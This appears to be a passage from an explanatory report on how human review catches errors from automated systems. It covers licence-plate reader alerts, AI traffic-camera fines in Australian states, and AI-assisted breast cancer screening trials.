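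Upchurch's lawsuit describes a worse failure. According to Atlanta Black Star (2025), the officer read the truck's plate to a dispatcher, who told him it was not the stolen one. The officer called for backup anyway. If that is true, the check worked and the officer disregarded the result.

A similar stop took place in Gunnison, Colorado, just after midnight on 27 September 2026. The Denver Focal's *Gunnison police stop mother and teens at gunpoint* (2026) draws on the police report and body-camera video. A Flock alert listed a plate that differed by one character from the plate on the car Kimberly Yadon was driving. Her daughter and the daughter's friend, both 15, were passengers. The photograph was blurred, and the officer thought it matched. He asked the dispatcher to look up the plate, then to try again with the letter O in place of a zero. Neither search found a stolen car. He followed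 the car, stopped it and drew his gun, then recognized the daughter from his work at her school. The listed plate turned out to belong to a trailer.

On 11 February 2026, a Flock camera in Sherwood, Arkansas, misread the plate of a couple's SUV. Police ordered the couple out at gunpoint and handcuffed them both while their six-week-old baby was in the back, according to the motoring website Carscoops. The officer later wrote in his report that he had confirmed the plate by eye before the stop, and he blamed its border for the mistake, according to a later Carscoops article. Perhaps the border misled both him and the camera, or perhaps he saw what the alert had led him to expect, which would be automation bias. A second officer who read the plate aloud without having seen the alert would have been a better safeguard against either error than the first officer's word.

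Jalopnik reports that Kentucky, Montana, New Hampshire, Oregon, Virginia and Washington have laws requiring police to verify an alert before a stop. California has no such law, so Roseville's procedure is the department's own choice. A law gives officers a clear duty and injured drivers a stronger argument in court. But San Francisco and Toledo both told their officers to check, and Sherwood's officer reported that he had, so a rule that only requires verification doesn't reliably prevent mistaken stops. Roseville's procedure is stronger because a dispatcher and an officer each look at the plate, and the officer can't make the stop until the department confirms the violation.

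### More alerts than anyone can check

Roseville's procedure would be hard to run in Oakland. Oakland's Flock cameras produced 1,099,837 alerts in 2025, more than 620,000 of them for stolen plates, according to Carscoops (2026). That is about 3,000 alerts a day. If each took two minutes to check, checking them would take about 100 hours of work a day, not counting time spent driving out to look for cars.

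According to Flock Safety's *Oakland CA PD Transparency Portal*, Oakland's policy is to verify every alert through the state's police database before acting on it. However, the police reportedly turned off stolen-vehicle alerts because they couldn't keep up. This prevents false alarms about stolen cars, but a stolen car can also pass a camera without any officer being alerted. KTVU's *Civil grand jury questions if OPD can accommodate new license plate readers* reports that a civil grand jury had already doubted that Oakland's police could respond to alerts from new cameras. The jury noted that they couldn't respond to all of the 11 alerts a day from ShotSpotter, a gunfire detection system.

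Raising the confidence threshold for an alert would reduce the load only if many alerts are misreads, and the published totals don't show how many are. A correctly read plate that matches an old record can have a very high confidence score. Removing old records from the list would prevent those alerts and help every other police force that uses the same records.

Grouping repeated alerts by plate might save even more work. In Los Angeles, each listed plate produced an average of eight or nine alerts in two months, partly because several police cars at one scene read the same plate. If Oakland's alerts repeated at that rate, 3,000 a day would involve about 350 plates, and checking each plate once would take 12 hours instead of 100. Oakland's alerts may repeat less often, because its cameras are fixed and don't end up together at one scene as police cars do.

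Officers could also start with the most serious cases, as the sorting office would do with its passports, if alerts showed why each plate was on the hot list. In Los Angeles, an alert doesn't immediately give the reason, so officers have to look it up before they know whether they are following a murder suspect or a stolen car.

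## What happens to each image in a system that issues traffic fines?

Police have to check a plate reader's alert while the car is driving away. Reviewers have much more time to check images from cameras that catch people holding a phone or not wearing a seatbelt, because the fine comes by post. Several Australian states use such cameras, and Queensland has published how many images get through each stage of checking.

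### From 208 million assessments to 114,000 fines

A Queensland camera photographs the number plate and front seats of every passing vehicle. Software from Acusensus, which supplies the cameras, looks for a driver holding a phone or someone not wearing a seatbelt properly. If it finds no likely offence, the system deletes the images. Otherwise, software hides irrelevant details and a person at the company checks the images. If the reviewer accepts them, they go to the Queensland Revenue Office, where two people decide whether to issue a fine. The driver receives copies of the images and can ask for a review or go to court.

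Queensland Audit Office's *Managing the ethical risks of artificial intelligence* (2025) gives rounded counts for 2024:

| Who checks | Assessments received | Passed on | Share passed on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software | 208.4 million | 2.7 million | 1.3% |
| Vendor's reviewer | 2.7 million | 137,000 | 5% |
| Two revenue office reviewers | 137,000 | 114,000 (fines) | 83% |

About one assessment in 1,800 ended in a fine. There were fewer cars than assessments, because the software can assess one photograph for both a phone and a seatbelt. The 114,000 fines include some that the state later withdrew, so they aren't a count of proven offences.

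The vendor's reviewers rejected 19 of every 20 cases that the software flagged. The revenue office then rejected about 23,000 of the cases they had accepted, which would have led to fines if there had been only one human check. The office accepted 83% of the cases it reviewed, which may mean that the vendor's staff had done their job well, or that later reviewers tend to go along with an earlier verdict.

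### A threshold set low on purpose

The software's job is to reduce the number of pictures people have to look at, so it can be useful even with a 95% rejection rate. At ten seconds each (an invented figure), checking 2.7 million cases would take 7,500 hours, or a year's work for four or five people. Checking all 208.4 million would take about 340 people.

A higher threshold would save some of that work but miss more offences. Suppose it halved the number of cases sent to the vendor's staff and missed 5% of the offences they now find. The vendor would save 3,750 hours, worth A$187,500 at A$50 an hour, and about 5,700 drivers would escape a fine. The saving would be about A$33 per missed offence, compared with a fine of over A$1,200.

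When a person checks every case the software flags, a false alarm usually takes only a few seconds to dismiss, but a miss is final because nobody looks at the picture again. It therefore makes sense to set the threshold low and let people remove the false alarms. A low threshold also sends more images to review, which, according to the Queensland auditors, lets staff check more of the software's answers while the vendor is still improving it.

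However, the low threshold reduces privacy. In 2024 the vendor's staff viewed and rejected about 2.6 million cases, most of which presumably showed people who had done nothing wrong. Queensland Department of Transport and Main Roads' *Privacy Impact Assessment* (2024), written by outside consultants, calls the programme a form of surveillance. It also mentions that someone inside the organisation had accessed and disclosed camera images without permission.

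### The offences that nobody counts

Queensland's table doesn't show how many offences the software missed. The software rejected 205.7 million assessments, and the system deletes images in which it finds no offence. The published counts would be the same whether one in 10,000 of those rejected assessments was an offence or one in 1,000. In the first case, the software missed about 20,600 offences and caught roughly 85% of the total. In the second, it missed about 206,000 and caught only 36%.

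When reviewers miss a violation, the evidence can also be lost, because the vendor deletes the images its staff reject. The revenue office was still keeping every image it received when the consultants examined the programme, so someone could have rechecked its rejections. The consultants advised against keeping all the images indefinitely, because a large store of them invites misuse.

Victoria's privacy rules make a similar compromise. *Reducing the Harm Caused by Distracted Drivers* (Victorian Auditor-General's Office, 2026) explains that the state must delete images within 24 hours if the software rejects them, and within 30 days if a person does. But it may keep images for up to six months to monitor the system, which gives it time to check a sample of the rejected ones. The state's justice department retrieves images from the cameras to test the software, and in 2025 it broke the rules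 by keeping some of them too long.

Comparing states doesn't reveal missed offences either. Victoria's cameras photographed 31,437,979 vehicles between July 2023 and September 2025, and police issued 188,493 fines, or one for every 167 vehicles. That rate looks about eleven times as high as Queensland's, but Queensland counts assessments instead of vehicles. Queensland's cameras may also be on roads where more drivers obey the law. Its software may miss more offences, but the totals aren't enough to tell.

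### What the auditors could and couldn't confirm

In Victoria, the contractor, Jenoptik, moves trailer-mounted cameras from site to site. Several people at Jenoptik independently check each flagged image and can reject it if they aren't sure what it shows, for example if the driver is holding something that may not be a phone. Rejecting unclear images makes a wrongful fine less likely but lets some offenders go. Victoria Police make the final decision, and staff who are unsure can ask a supervisor.

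The Victorian auditors concluded that this process works as intended and reduces the risk of wrongful fines. They also point out that the police have a reason to be careful, because they bear the cost and risk if a driver goes to court. Jenoptik and the police meet to discuss doubtful images, and Jenoptik uses the police's decisions to improve its own checks.

The auditors were less satisfied with the evidence about performance. The justice department holds Jenoptik to 21 targets, including some for how accurately its software and staff identify offences. It checks some results against samples of Jenoptik's data but accepts the company's figures for others without verifying them. It also failed to record what happened to a software update it approved in March 2024, and until December 2025 it couldn't be certain which version the cameras were using. An accuracy figure from before March 2024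 might therefore have applied to software that some cameras no longer ran.

Queensland's transport department also audits the software's results against human assessments every week and meets the vendor every quarter to discuss its targets. But the Queensland Audit Office found that the department had not done a full ethical risk assessment, so it didn't know whether its safeguards covered all the risks. In 2022, the privacy consultants recommended that the department study the accuracy of reviewers' decisions over time, but two years later nobody had done so.

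Members of parliament have also struggled to get error rates. In February 2025, one asked Queensland's transport minister how often the software raised false alarms or missed offences in testing, and what share of fines drivers successfully contested. The reply, in Queensland Parliament's *Question on Notice No. 81* (2025), contains none of these figures and refers questions about enforcement procedures to the treasurer.

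The Victorian auditors read documents, interviewed staff and watched them check images. That is good evidence that the review stages exist and that people follow them, but it doesn't show what share of fines are wrong. To measure that, someone would have to judge a random sample of the fines again.

### When the picture is right and the fine is wrong

Some fines and penalties are wrong even when the picture is read correctly. Information Age's *AI seatbelt camera wrongly fined 1,842 drivers* reports that Queensland mistakenly gave 1,842 drivers double demerit points in cases where passengers weren't wearing seatbelts. The authorities blamed a "design fault". A reviewer who looked only at the photograph could have been right about the seatbelt and still missed the error in the penalty.

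Medical exemptions cause a similar problem. In Queensland Parliament's *Public Briefing* (2025), the committee's chair, James Lister, described constituents who had medical reasons for not wearing a seatbelt. One had kept a doctor's letter in the glove box for 38 years, and police officers had always accepted it. The letter wasn't visible to the camera, and the state now wanted a new form. Replacing a roadside stop with a photograph had removed the driver's chance to explain, which had served as a check even though nobody had listed it as one.

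Drivers who have a valid exemption or were given the wrong number of points have to get the mistake corrected after the fine arrives. An appeal is the last fallback, and it works only if the driver notices the mistake and has time to contest it. The photographs help because few people remember how a passenger was wearing a seatbelt on a morning weeks earlier. If the driver has already lost a licence, a refund doesn't fully undo the mistake.

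### Why neither 60% nor 4% is the error rate

Western Australia began fining drivers with similar cameras in October 2025. By 17 April 2026 it had issued 53,890 seatbelt fines, according to WhichCar, a motoring website. Drivers asked for a review of 3,381 of them, and the state withdrew 2,043, which is 60% of those challenged and just under 4% of all fines.

In Bunch's *AI-camera traffic fines withdrawn after drivers appeal*, the state's road safety minister, Reece Whitby, cites the lower figure as evidence that "the vast majority of fines are accurate" and that drivers who complain get a fair hearing. 4x4 Australia's *Heavy-handed AI seatbelt fines overturned in WA amid wave of appeals* reports that critics say the system makes drivers prove their case after they are fined. The state had warned that reviews could take up to 20 working days because it had so many to process.

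The 60% is almost certainly higher than the true error rate, because people who think a fine is wrong are more likely to challenge it. The 4% is calculated as if all 50,509 unchallenged fines were correct. Some of the drivers who received them may have been innocent but paid because they were busy, didn't know how to appeal or doubted that they would win.

The 4% could also be too high, since not every withdrawal corrected a mistake. Smy reports in *State waives over $1 million in fines from AI-assisted road safety cameras* that, according to Whitby, the state had waived some fines for people who got several in quick succession before they knew about the cameras. In those cases, the software and the reviewers may have judged every image correctly.

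The true rate depends on two numbers that the state hasn't published. The table shows what different guesses would imply, assuming that the state was right to uphold the other 1,338 challenged fines:

| Withdrawn fines that were mistakes | Unchallenged fines that were mistakes | Share of all fines that were wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Half | None | 1.9% |
| All | None | 3.8% |
| All | 5% | 8.5% |
| All | 20% | 22.5% |

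The guess about unchallenged fines matters most because there are so many of these fines. Appeals can't provide that number, however carefully the state handles them, but they can show what kinds of mistake occur. If many successful appeals involved seatbelts that matched the colour of a shirt, for example, the state could tell its reviewers to look out for such cases.

### What if nobody looked?

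New South Wales may instead remove the human check. WhichCar reports that the state's transport agency has proposed a fully automatic process, in which software would examine the images and the system would issue fines without a person verifying them. The site describes the proposal as part of the state's 2026 Road Safety Action Plan, but the items it lists from the plan are less specific. They include evaluating new and enhanced camera programmes and testing technology to support automated enforcement against high-risk behaviour, neither of which necessarily means removing reviewers. The proposal had not yet gone before the state government when WhichCar published its report.

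The agency aims to streamline the process. Faster fines could help, because a driver who hears about the first offence within a day has a chance to change before committing many more. Fewer strangers would also look at photographs of people in their cars. Critics warn of a repeat of Robodebt, an automated federal scheme that demanded money from welfare recipients and that a court later found unlawful.

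Collis (2026), in *AI road cameras rake in $100m as drivers fight fines*, reports that in the first year of seatbelt enforcement the software flagged 85,328 possible offences and the state issued 72,104 fines. Reviewers therefore rejected 13,224 of the flagged cases, or 15.5%. Those cases would also have led to fines if the state had fined everyone the software flagged.

Those totals probably don't cover the full year. Collis also reports more than 126,000 seatbelt fines for 2024–25, and NSW Government's *Buckle up* mentions about 75,000 offences involving passengers alone. If reviewers rejected the same share of detections throughout the year, 126,000 fines would mean about 149,000 detections and 23,000 rejections. Without reviewers, those 23,000 drivers would also have been fined A$423 each, or about A$9.8 million in total. Some of them would have been guilty, since a reviewer may reject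 a picture just because it is unclear.

Appeals would catch only some of the extra mistakes. If a third of the 23,000 drivers appealed and all of them won, more than 15,000 would still pay. The state would also have nearly 8,000 more appeals to handle, and a person would have to look at those pictures anyway. Western Australia was already warning of delays with about 6,500 challenges a year.

Human review is cheap by comparison. If checking an image takes two minutes and costs A$2, checking all 149,000 would cost about A$300,000. Under Chow's rule, if a wrongful fine costs A$423 and reviewers never make mistakes, the software should issue a fine unchecked only when the chance of a mistake is below 2 / 423, or about 0.5%. That limit would be higher if reviewers sometimes made mistakes, but 15.5% of detections in New South Wales were rejected, a rate far above 0.5%.

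The estimate of 23,000 could be far too low. New South Wales's rejection rate is close to the 17% at Queensland's revenue office, which receives only images that a person has already accepted. If people in New South Wales had also removed the most obvious mistakes before anyone counted the 85,328, the software would have raised many more false alarms. In Queensland, fining every case that the software flagged in 2024 would have led to 2.7 million fines instead of 114,000.

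No state would do that without first raising the threshold, which would make the software miss more offences. A more cautious version of the proposal could issue automatic fines only for images with the highest scores and send the rest to human reviewers. People would still be fined wrongly when the software gave a high score to an image that showed no offence. Avinash Singh, a defence lawyer whom Collis quotes, says his firm has handled cases in which the technology mistook wallets, glasses cases and battery packs for phones. A glasses case held to the ear might get a very high score.

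The threshold would also need regular adjustment, because the cameras change how people drive. The New South Wales government says that seatbelt offences fell by 60% in the first year. If they fell by another 60% and the number of false alarms stayed the same, the share of detections that reviewers reject would rise from 15.5% to about 31%, even though the software had not become less accurate.

Queensland would have to change its law before trying any of this, because an authorised officer must judge each case before the state issues a fine. In New South Wales, the transport agency told Collis in February 2026 that trained staff still review every image that may show an offence before any further action.

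## Does adding AI to human readers make breast screening safer?

Radiologists have traditionally looked at every breast screening image, whereas people in traffic enforcement see only the pictures that software has flagged. Hospitals are now using software to check or replace some of the radiologists' work. In the first randomised trial, radiologists with AI found more cancers than pairs of radiologists without it, raised about as many false alarms and did much less reading. The trial did not measure whether fewer women died.

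### Two readers for every mammogram

European screening programmes usually use double reading, in which two radiologists read each mammogram (an X-ray of the breast). If the image looks suspicious, they may recall the woman for more tests. Programmes settle doubtful cases differently. In Germany, if either reader is suspicious, both discuss the image with a head radiologist, as Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues (2025) explain in *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening*. In Copenhagen, readers who disagree consult a third radiologist, according to *Long-term risk of screen-detected and interval breast cancer after false-positive results*.

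Double reading therefore tolerates mistakes by either reader. If one radiologist misses a cancer, the other may flag it. If one raises a false alarm, it can be dismissed in the discussion before the woman hears anything.

However, the second reader finds fewer extra cancers than one might expect. *Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading* (Lång, Josefsson and colleagues, 2023) cites an estimate that double reading finds 0.44 more cancers per 1,000 women than single reading, or about one cancer in eleven in a programme that finds five per 1,000. Two radiologists probably tend to miss the same faint tumours, and in some places, such as the Swedish region of Skåne, they aren't fully independent because the second reader can see the first reader's verdict.

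Cancers that neither reader detects may later appear as interval cancers, which doctors diagnose after a clear screening result and before the next screening is due. Some of these tumours grow quickly or don't show up on an X-ray, so not all of them are reading mistakes. But when researchers re-examined the earlier mammograms, they found highly suspicious signs in about 20–30% of cases. Interval cancers also tend to have a worse outlook than cancers found at screening. Apart from a fall in deaths, a fall in interval cancers would be the best evidence that a change has made screening safer.

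### Software that marked too much

Computer-aided detection (CAD) software marks suspicious spots on a mammogram for the radiologist to check after reading the image. US regulators approved CAD in 1998, and by 2008 radiologists used it on 74% of American mammograms, according to *Artificial Intelligence Applications in Breast Imaging*.

*Modern Breast Cancer Detection* describes a promising early study in which computer-aided detection (CAD) increased the number of cancers found by 19.5%, while the share of women recalled rose from 6.5% to 7.7%. But the radiologists rejected 97.4% of the marks CAD made.

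Joshua Fenton and colleagues studied ordinary American clinics from 1998 to 2002 and reported in 2007 that radiologists became less accurate overall when they used computer-aided detection (CAD), and that biopsies rose by about a fifth. Lång and colleagues add that in Fenton's study, detection of in situ cancers, which haven't spread into surrounding tissue, rose by 34%, although this could have been chance, while detection of invasive cancers, which have, did not rise. *New Frontiers in Breast Cancer Imaging* reports that later research on digital mammograms also found no gain in accuracy.

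The number of false marks probably explains much of this. A radiologist who must dismiss dozens of marks for each useful one will sometimes recall a healthy woman because of a false mark or dismiss a true one out of habit. Many clinics adopted CAD before anyone knew how it would work in everyday use, which is a good reason to test its successors in randomised trials.

### The Swedish trial

The Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence (MASAI) trial randomly assigned 105,934 women who attended screening in southwest Sweden between April 2021 and December 2022 to ordinary double reading or to reading with AI. In the AI group, the software Transpara gave each mammogram a risk score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read mammograms with scores of 1 to 9, and two read those with a score of 10.

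The radiologists could see the score from the start. For scores of 8 and above, the software could also mark suspicious areas, but the radiologists were told to study the image before turning the marks on. The researchers wanted the scores to make the radiologists more alert with high-risk images and lead them to recall fewer women with low-risk ones. Before each session, a radiologist rolled a die to decide which group's images to read.

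*Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer detected in the Mammography Screening* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025) reports the cancers found and the amount of reading. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) adds two years of follow-up. Sensitivity here is the share of all known cancers that screening found, and specificity is the share of women without cancer whom screening correctly cleared.

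| | Reading with AI | Ordinary double reading |
|---|---|---|
| Women analysed | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Women recalled | 1,110 | 1,027 |
| False alarms | 772 | 765 |
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |

Radiologists in the AI group found 29% more cancers with 44% fewer readings. The increase in detection is unlikely to be due to chance, since its 95% confidence interval runs from 9% to 51%.

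Most images could do without a second reader because few of them showed cancer. Lång and colleagues give a breakdown for the first 39,996 women in the AI group:

| Risk score | Women | Cancers found | Women screened per cancer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–7 | 30,464 | 6 | about 5,000 |
| 8–9 | 6,351 | 30 | 212 |
| 10 | 2,875 | 208 | 14 |

Single readers found 36 cancers among the images with scores of 1 to 9. If a second reader would have found another tenth, as double reading usually does, using only one reader missed about four cancers. Low-scoring cancers may be harder to see, so the number missed could be higher. But the AI group had 41 more cancers detected than the comparison group at that stage, so the trade was still worthwhile.

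The radiologists also rejected much of what the software flagged. Their instructions were to recall women whose scores were in the top 1%, unless the finding was an obvious false alarm, but they recalled only 38.9% of them. If they had recalled everyone with a score of 10, about 3,800 women would have come back for tests instead of 1,110.

### Why 12% fewer may not be fewer

The interval cancer rate was 12% lower in the AI group, but that doesn't prove the AI prevented any interval cancers. The rates correspond to about 82 cases in the AI group and 93 in the other. If the two methods were equally good, chance alone would produce a gap at least that large about 41% of the time.

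MASAI was a non-inferiority trial, which tests whether a new method is worse than the old one by more than a margin fixed in advance. The researchers chose a margin of 20% because they were weighing interval cancers against the work saved. The interval cancer rate with AI was 0.88 times the rate with ordinary double reading (95% confidence interval 0.65 to 1.18). Double reading had 176 interval cancers per 100,000 women, so the result is compatible with about 114 to 208 per 100,000 in the AI group. The upper end is just below the limit of 211, so the trial met its goal.

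The trial therefore gives good evidence against a rise of more than 20% in interval cancers. It doesn't rule out a smaller rise or establish a fall, because the confidence interval includes 1. A trial with the same rates would need roughly five times as many women to distinguish a 12% reduction from chance.

In *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*, an expert panel describes the 12% reduction as nonsignificant. Some other accounts treat it as established. In Science Media Centre Spain's *A clinical trial involving more than 100,000 women shows that AI improves* (2026), Ignacio Miranda Gómez, a breast radiologist in Barcelona, called it a clinically relevant improvement.

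The AI group had fewer invasive interval cancers (75 against 89) and fewer that were larger than two centimetres or had spread into nearby tissue (38 against 48). But Gommers and colleagues present these comparisons as descriptive, and the numbers are small. For a programme short of radiologists, it may be enough that screening with AI was no worse, within the chosen margin, and needed far fewer readings.

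### An alert after the radiologist says no

German radiologists used AI differently in a study called PRAIM, which covered 461,818 women at 12 screening sites between July 2021 and February 2023. Two radiologists still read every image, and one or both could use software from the company Vara, some of whose staff co-wrote the study. The software tagged more than half of the images as normal. For the 1.5% it rated most suspicious, it gave no warning until the radiologist had decided. If the radiologist had judged the image normal, the software then showed an alert with the suspicious area marked, and the radiologist had to confirm or change the decision.

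Eisemann and colleagues report what happened to these images among the 260,739 women in the AI group:

| Stage | Number |
|---|---|
| Software rated the image highly suspicious | 3,959 |
| Radiologist had passed it and saw an alert | 2,233 |
| Radiologist changed the decision | 1,077 |
| Women recalled | 541 |
| Cancers diagnosed | 204 |

There was one cancer for every 11 alerts. Radiologists accepted 48% of the alerts, compared with 2.6% of the marks in the early CAD study. Alerts appeared for fewer than one woman in 100, so radiologists had less reason to get used to ignoring them. Showing them only after the first decision also limits automation bias, since the radiologist has already judged the image without the alert.

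Eisemann and colleagues say that the 204 cancers would otherwise have been missed, although the other radiologist might have caught some of them. Some of the women whose scans triggered the 1,156 rejected alerts may also turn out to have had cancer, but this will become clearer only with longer follow-up.

The study estimates that radiologists found 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 5.7 without, an increase of 17.6%. The recall rate was about the same. But the study was not randomized. The radiologists chose whether to use the AI software for each image, and they could often see the "normal" tag before choosing. Some used the AI software to read the images tagged normal, then switched to their usual program for the rest, partly for its better zoom functions. This left more of the suspicious images in the comparison group.

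The researchers discovered this while collecting data and changed their analysis to adjust for it. Before adjustment, radiologists recalled 44.5 women per 1,000 in the AI group and 38.4 in the other. After adjustment, the figures were 37.4 and 38.3. Several other methods of adjustment gave similar results, and a test with a made-up intervention found almost no effect, as it should have. These checks make the result more credible, but statistical adjustment can correct only for differences the researchers know about, whereas random assignment in MASAI balanced the unknown ones too.

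The "normal" tag may also have made some readers less careful. Radiologists spent a median of 16 seconds on images with the tag and 30 seconds on images with neither a tag nor an alert. They found 20 cancers among the 154,891 images tagged normal in the AI group. In the comparison group, which they read without the AI software, they found 25 among 107,164 such images. At that rate, they would have found about 36 in the AI group. The gap of 16 could be due to chance or to the way radiologists chose their software, and it is much smaller than the 204 cancers that followed alerts. But it is what one would expect if radiologists look less closely at images already tagged normal.

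### What catches the software's misses

The effect of AI on safety depends on where a programme puts it, because each position leaves different people to catch its mistakes.

| Position of the software | Who can catch a cancer it misses | What can catch a cancer a radiologist misses |
|---|---|---|
| Replaces one of two radiologists | The remaining radiologist | The software, if reviewers agree with it |
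| Sorts images before reading | One radiologist for low scores, two for high scores | A second radiologist for high scores; marks for scores of 8 and above |
| Checks images after both radiologists | Either radiologist | The other radiologist, then the software if reviewers agree with it |

When AI replaces one of the two radiologists, each image still gets two separate judgements. In ScreenTrustCAD, a Swedish study, one radiologist with AI found 4% more cancers than two radiologists, with a confidence interval from no change to 9% more, according to *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography*. If the AI misses a cancer, the remaining radiologist has to spot it, and colleagues then have to agree that the finding warrants a recall.

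Those colleagues also decide what happens when only the software flags a mammogram. Warren, Venton and colleagues (2026) tested this step in *Impact of using artificial intelligence as a second reader in breast screening*, using past mammograms from 45,602 women at two London centres. They replaced the second reader's verdict with that of Google's AI and had pairs of readers settle the doubtful cases as they would at work. The final results were no worse than those of two human readers, within a margin of five percentage points.

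The reviewers dismissed about 3,900 false alarms from the AI or the first reader. They also overruled the AI in 93 cases where the woman had cancer or developed it later. Of these, 28 became interval cancers and 52 were found at the next screening. The AI or the first reader had flagged about a third of such later cancers, but only 8–9% remained flagged after review.

Some of the 93 decisions were understandable. In 36 of the 84 cases where experts had recorded the cancer's position, the AI had marked the wrong place. The reviewers also often had older mammograms for comparison, and a spot that hasn't changed in three years is less worrying than a new one. But a check that removes thousands of false alarms will also remove some correct warnings, because the two are hard to tell apart when the AI can't show why it flagged a mammogram.

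This arrangement also shifts some of the work from reading to review. The number of reviews rose by 142% at the centre that reviewed only disagreements and by 22% at the one that already reviewed every proposed recall. Assuming that a review takes five times as long as a reading, Warren and colleagues estimate that reading time would still fall by 40%. But radiologists also do other work, and *How much radiologist time can be saved by implementing AI in screen-reading* finds that halving screen reading in Norway would have only a low to moderate effect on their total workload.

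When software sorts the images, as in MASAI, a cancer with a low score gets only one reader, who also knows that the score is low. That reader is an important safeguard. In *Possible strategies for use of artificial intelligence in screen-reading of mammograms*, a Norwegian simulation, detection fell from 0.61% of examinations to 0.53% when no one read those with scores of 1 to 9, which means about one in eight of the detected cancers would have been missed.

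If AI checks images only after two radiologists have read them, a cancer it misses leaves the woman no worse off than she would have been without the AI. In the Scottish trial that de Vries and colleagues describe, the software checked only images that the normal process had cleared. Reviewers looked again at the 1,345 it flagged, recalled 55 women and found 11 cancers that routine reading had missed. Four of the 11 had already been through a review at which the readers decided against recall.

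Each additional cancer found required about 122 extra reviews. The German radiologists saw only 11 alerts per cancer, but their alerts were limited to the most suspicious images and could appear before a second radiologist had read the image. De Vries and colleagues also simulated a combination in which the AI replaced the second reader when it agreed with the first that an image was clear, and checked for missed cancers afterwards. This combination still found all 11 extra cancers and would have cut the workload by up to 31%.

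Where the AI sits in the reading process also matters when it can't read an image. In Scotland, a computer fault kept the images of 4,992 women from reaching the AI, and it couldn't read the images of another 1,260 because they fell outside its intended use. All of these women still had ordinary double reading. A programme that had replaced its second reader with AI would need to notice such a fault and find another radiologist. In MASAI, 342 images went to standard reading when the software failed, which is easy enough at that scale but would be much harder with thousands of images in a week.

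### Cancers that might never have caused harm

Finding more cancers helps only if some of them would have become dangerous. Overdiagnosis means finding a cancer that would never have harmed the woman. She may then have surgery and other treatment she didn't need. The risk is greatest with low-grade in situ cancers, many of which may never spread.

PRAIM gives some reason for concern. Screening with AI found one extra cancer per 1,000 women, and about 60% of the extra cancers were in situ. The estimated rate of in situ cancers was 1.4 per 1,000 with AI and 0.8 without. The estimated rise in invasive cancers, from 4.8 to 5.2 per 1,000, could have been due to chance. In MASAI, 23 of the 76 extra cancers were in situ and 53 were invasive.

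Hernström and colleagues reply that low-grade in situ cancers, which are the most likely to be harmless, did not increase in MASAI. Of the extra in situ cancers, 12 were high-grade and nine were intermediate-grade. Most of the additional invasive cancers were small and had not reached the lymph nodes, which the European panel sees as a sign of benefit rather than overdiagnosis.

That argument is only partly convincing. Early treatment can help most with small cancers that haven't spread, but a harmless invasive cancer would look much the same. The largest rise by grade was in grade I invasive cancers, the least aggressive kind, from 67 to 100. But triple-negative cancers, which generally have a poorer outlook, also rose, from 6 to 16, and few doctors would want to leave those untreated.

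Screening with AI found 76 more cancers, but there were only about 11 fewer interval cancers over the next two years. That difference doesn't show how many of the extra cancers were overdiagnosed. Some of the other 65 would probably have been found at the next screening, and finding them earlier may have made treatment easier. Others might have stayed hidden for many years or for life. Overdiagnosis would also raise the trial's sensitivity figure, because each harmless cancer that screening finds counts as a correct detection.

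Later screenings should help distinguish between these explanations. If AI mainly finds dangerous cancers sooner, women in the AI group should have fewer cancers at their next screening, especially advanced ones. If the number found stays high and advanced cancers don't become rarer, overdiagnosis is more likely.

### Will it work elsewhere?

MASAI tested one AI product with one make of mammography machine, and radiologists at a single Swedish hospital read all the images. Most of the radiologists had more than five years' experience. They recalled about 2% of women, roughly half the rate in the German and London studies, so they may have been unusually good at rejecting false alarms. The trial did not record race or ethnicity.

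Some of these objections don't apply to PRAIM, which involved 119 radiologists and machines from five manufacturers. *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography* reports that detection also rose by 13.8% in a Korean study where each image normally has one reader. But these studies used the software in different ways. The review calculates an average effect for MASAI, ScreenTrustCAD and the Korean study, but advises against using it because the three studies were designed to answer different questions.

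Sossavi and colleagues combined studies covering more than a million examinations and found almost the same detection rate with AI as with ordinary double reading. Among the studies in which AI sorted the images, MASAI's gain was unusually large. However, studies of old mammograms can understate AI's benefit. If the AI flags a mammogram that the original readers had cleared, nobody called the woman back for tests at the time, so the researchers may never learn whether she had a cancer that could have been found then.

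Even the same product can change between versions. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading* compared the version of Transpara used in the MASAI trial with a newer one on Norwegian images. The older version gave the top score to 87.1% of the cancers that screening had found, and the newer one to 93.5%. The newer version did better, but a hospital buying the software today wouldn't be using exactly what the trial tested. Local conditions matter as well. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* reports that when researchers ran Google's AI at 12 British sites without letting it affect care, the pattern of scores differed from that in earlier data, and they concluded that the thresholds needed resetting.

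Some programmes already use AI in routine screening. De Vries and colleagues report that with AI, radiologists in the Danish capital region find about one more cancer per 1,000 women and recall a fifth fewer women, though the comparison was not randomised. Sweden and Denmark are adopting AI in large part because they are short of radiologists, according to ScienceBlog's *AI catches more breast cancers and cuts radiologist workload by nearly half*, which also mentions randomised trials in Norway, Australia and the UK.

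The British trial, EDITH, has started inviting women. It will test whether most images need only one specialist instead of two, though a specialist will still see every scan, according to NHS England's *First women join world-leading AI-assisted NHS breast screening trial*. The organisers plan to include 660,000 women at about 30 centres and compare several AI systems, according to the University of Warwick's *EDITH Participant Information Sheet* (2026). They will count interval cancers and examine how well each system works for different groups of women. With six times as many participants as MASAI, the trial may be large enough to show whether a 12% reduction is real, although dividing the women among several systems would make each comparison smaller.

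## Can a medical image be judged with no clinician looking at it?

In the breast screening trials, at least one radiologist still looked at every mammogram. Some systems for diabetic eye disease give a result without any clinician looking at the images. A wrong result then has to be caught later, when a specialist examines the patient or at the next screening.

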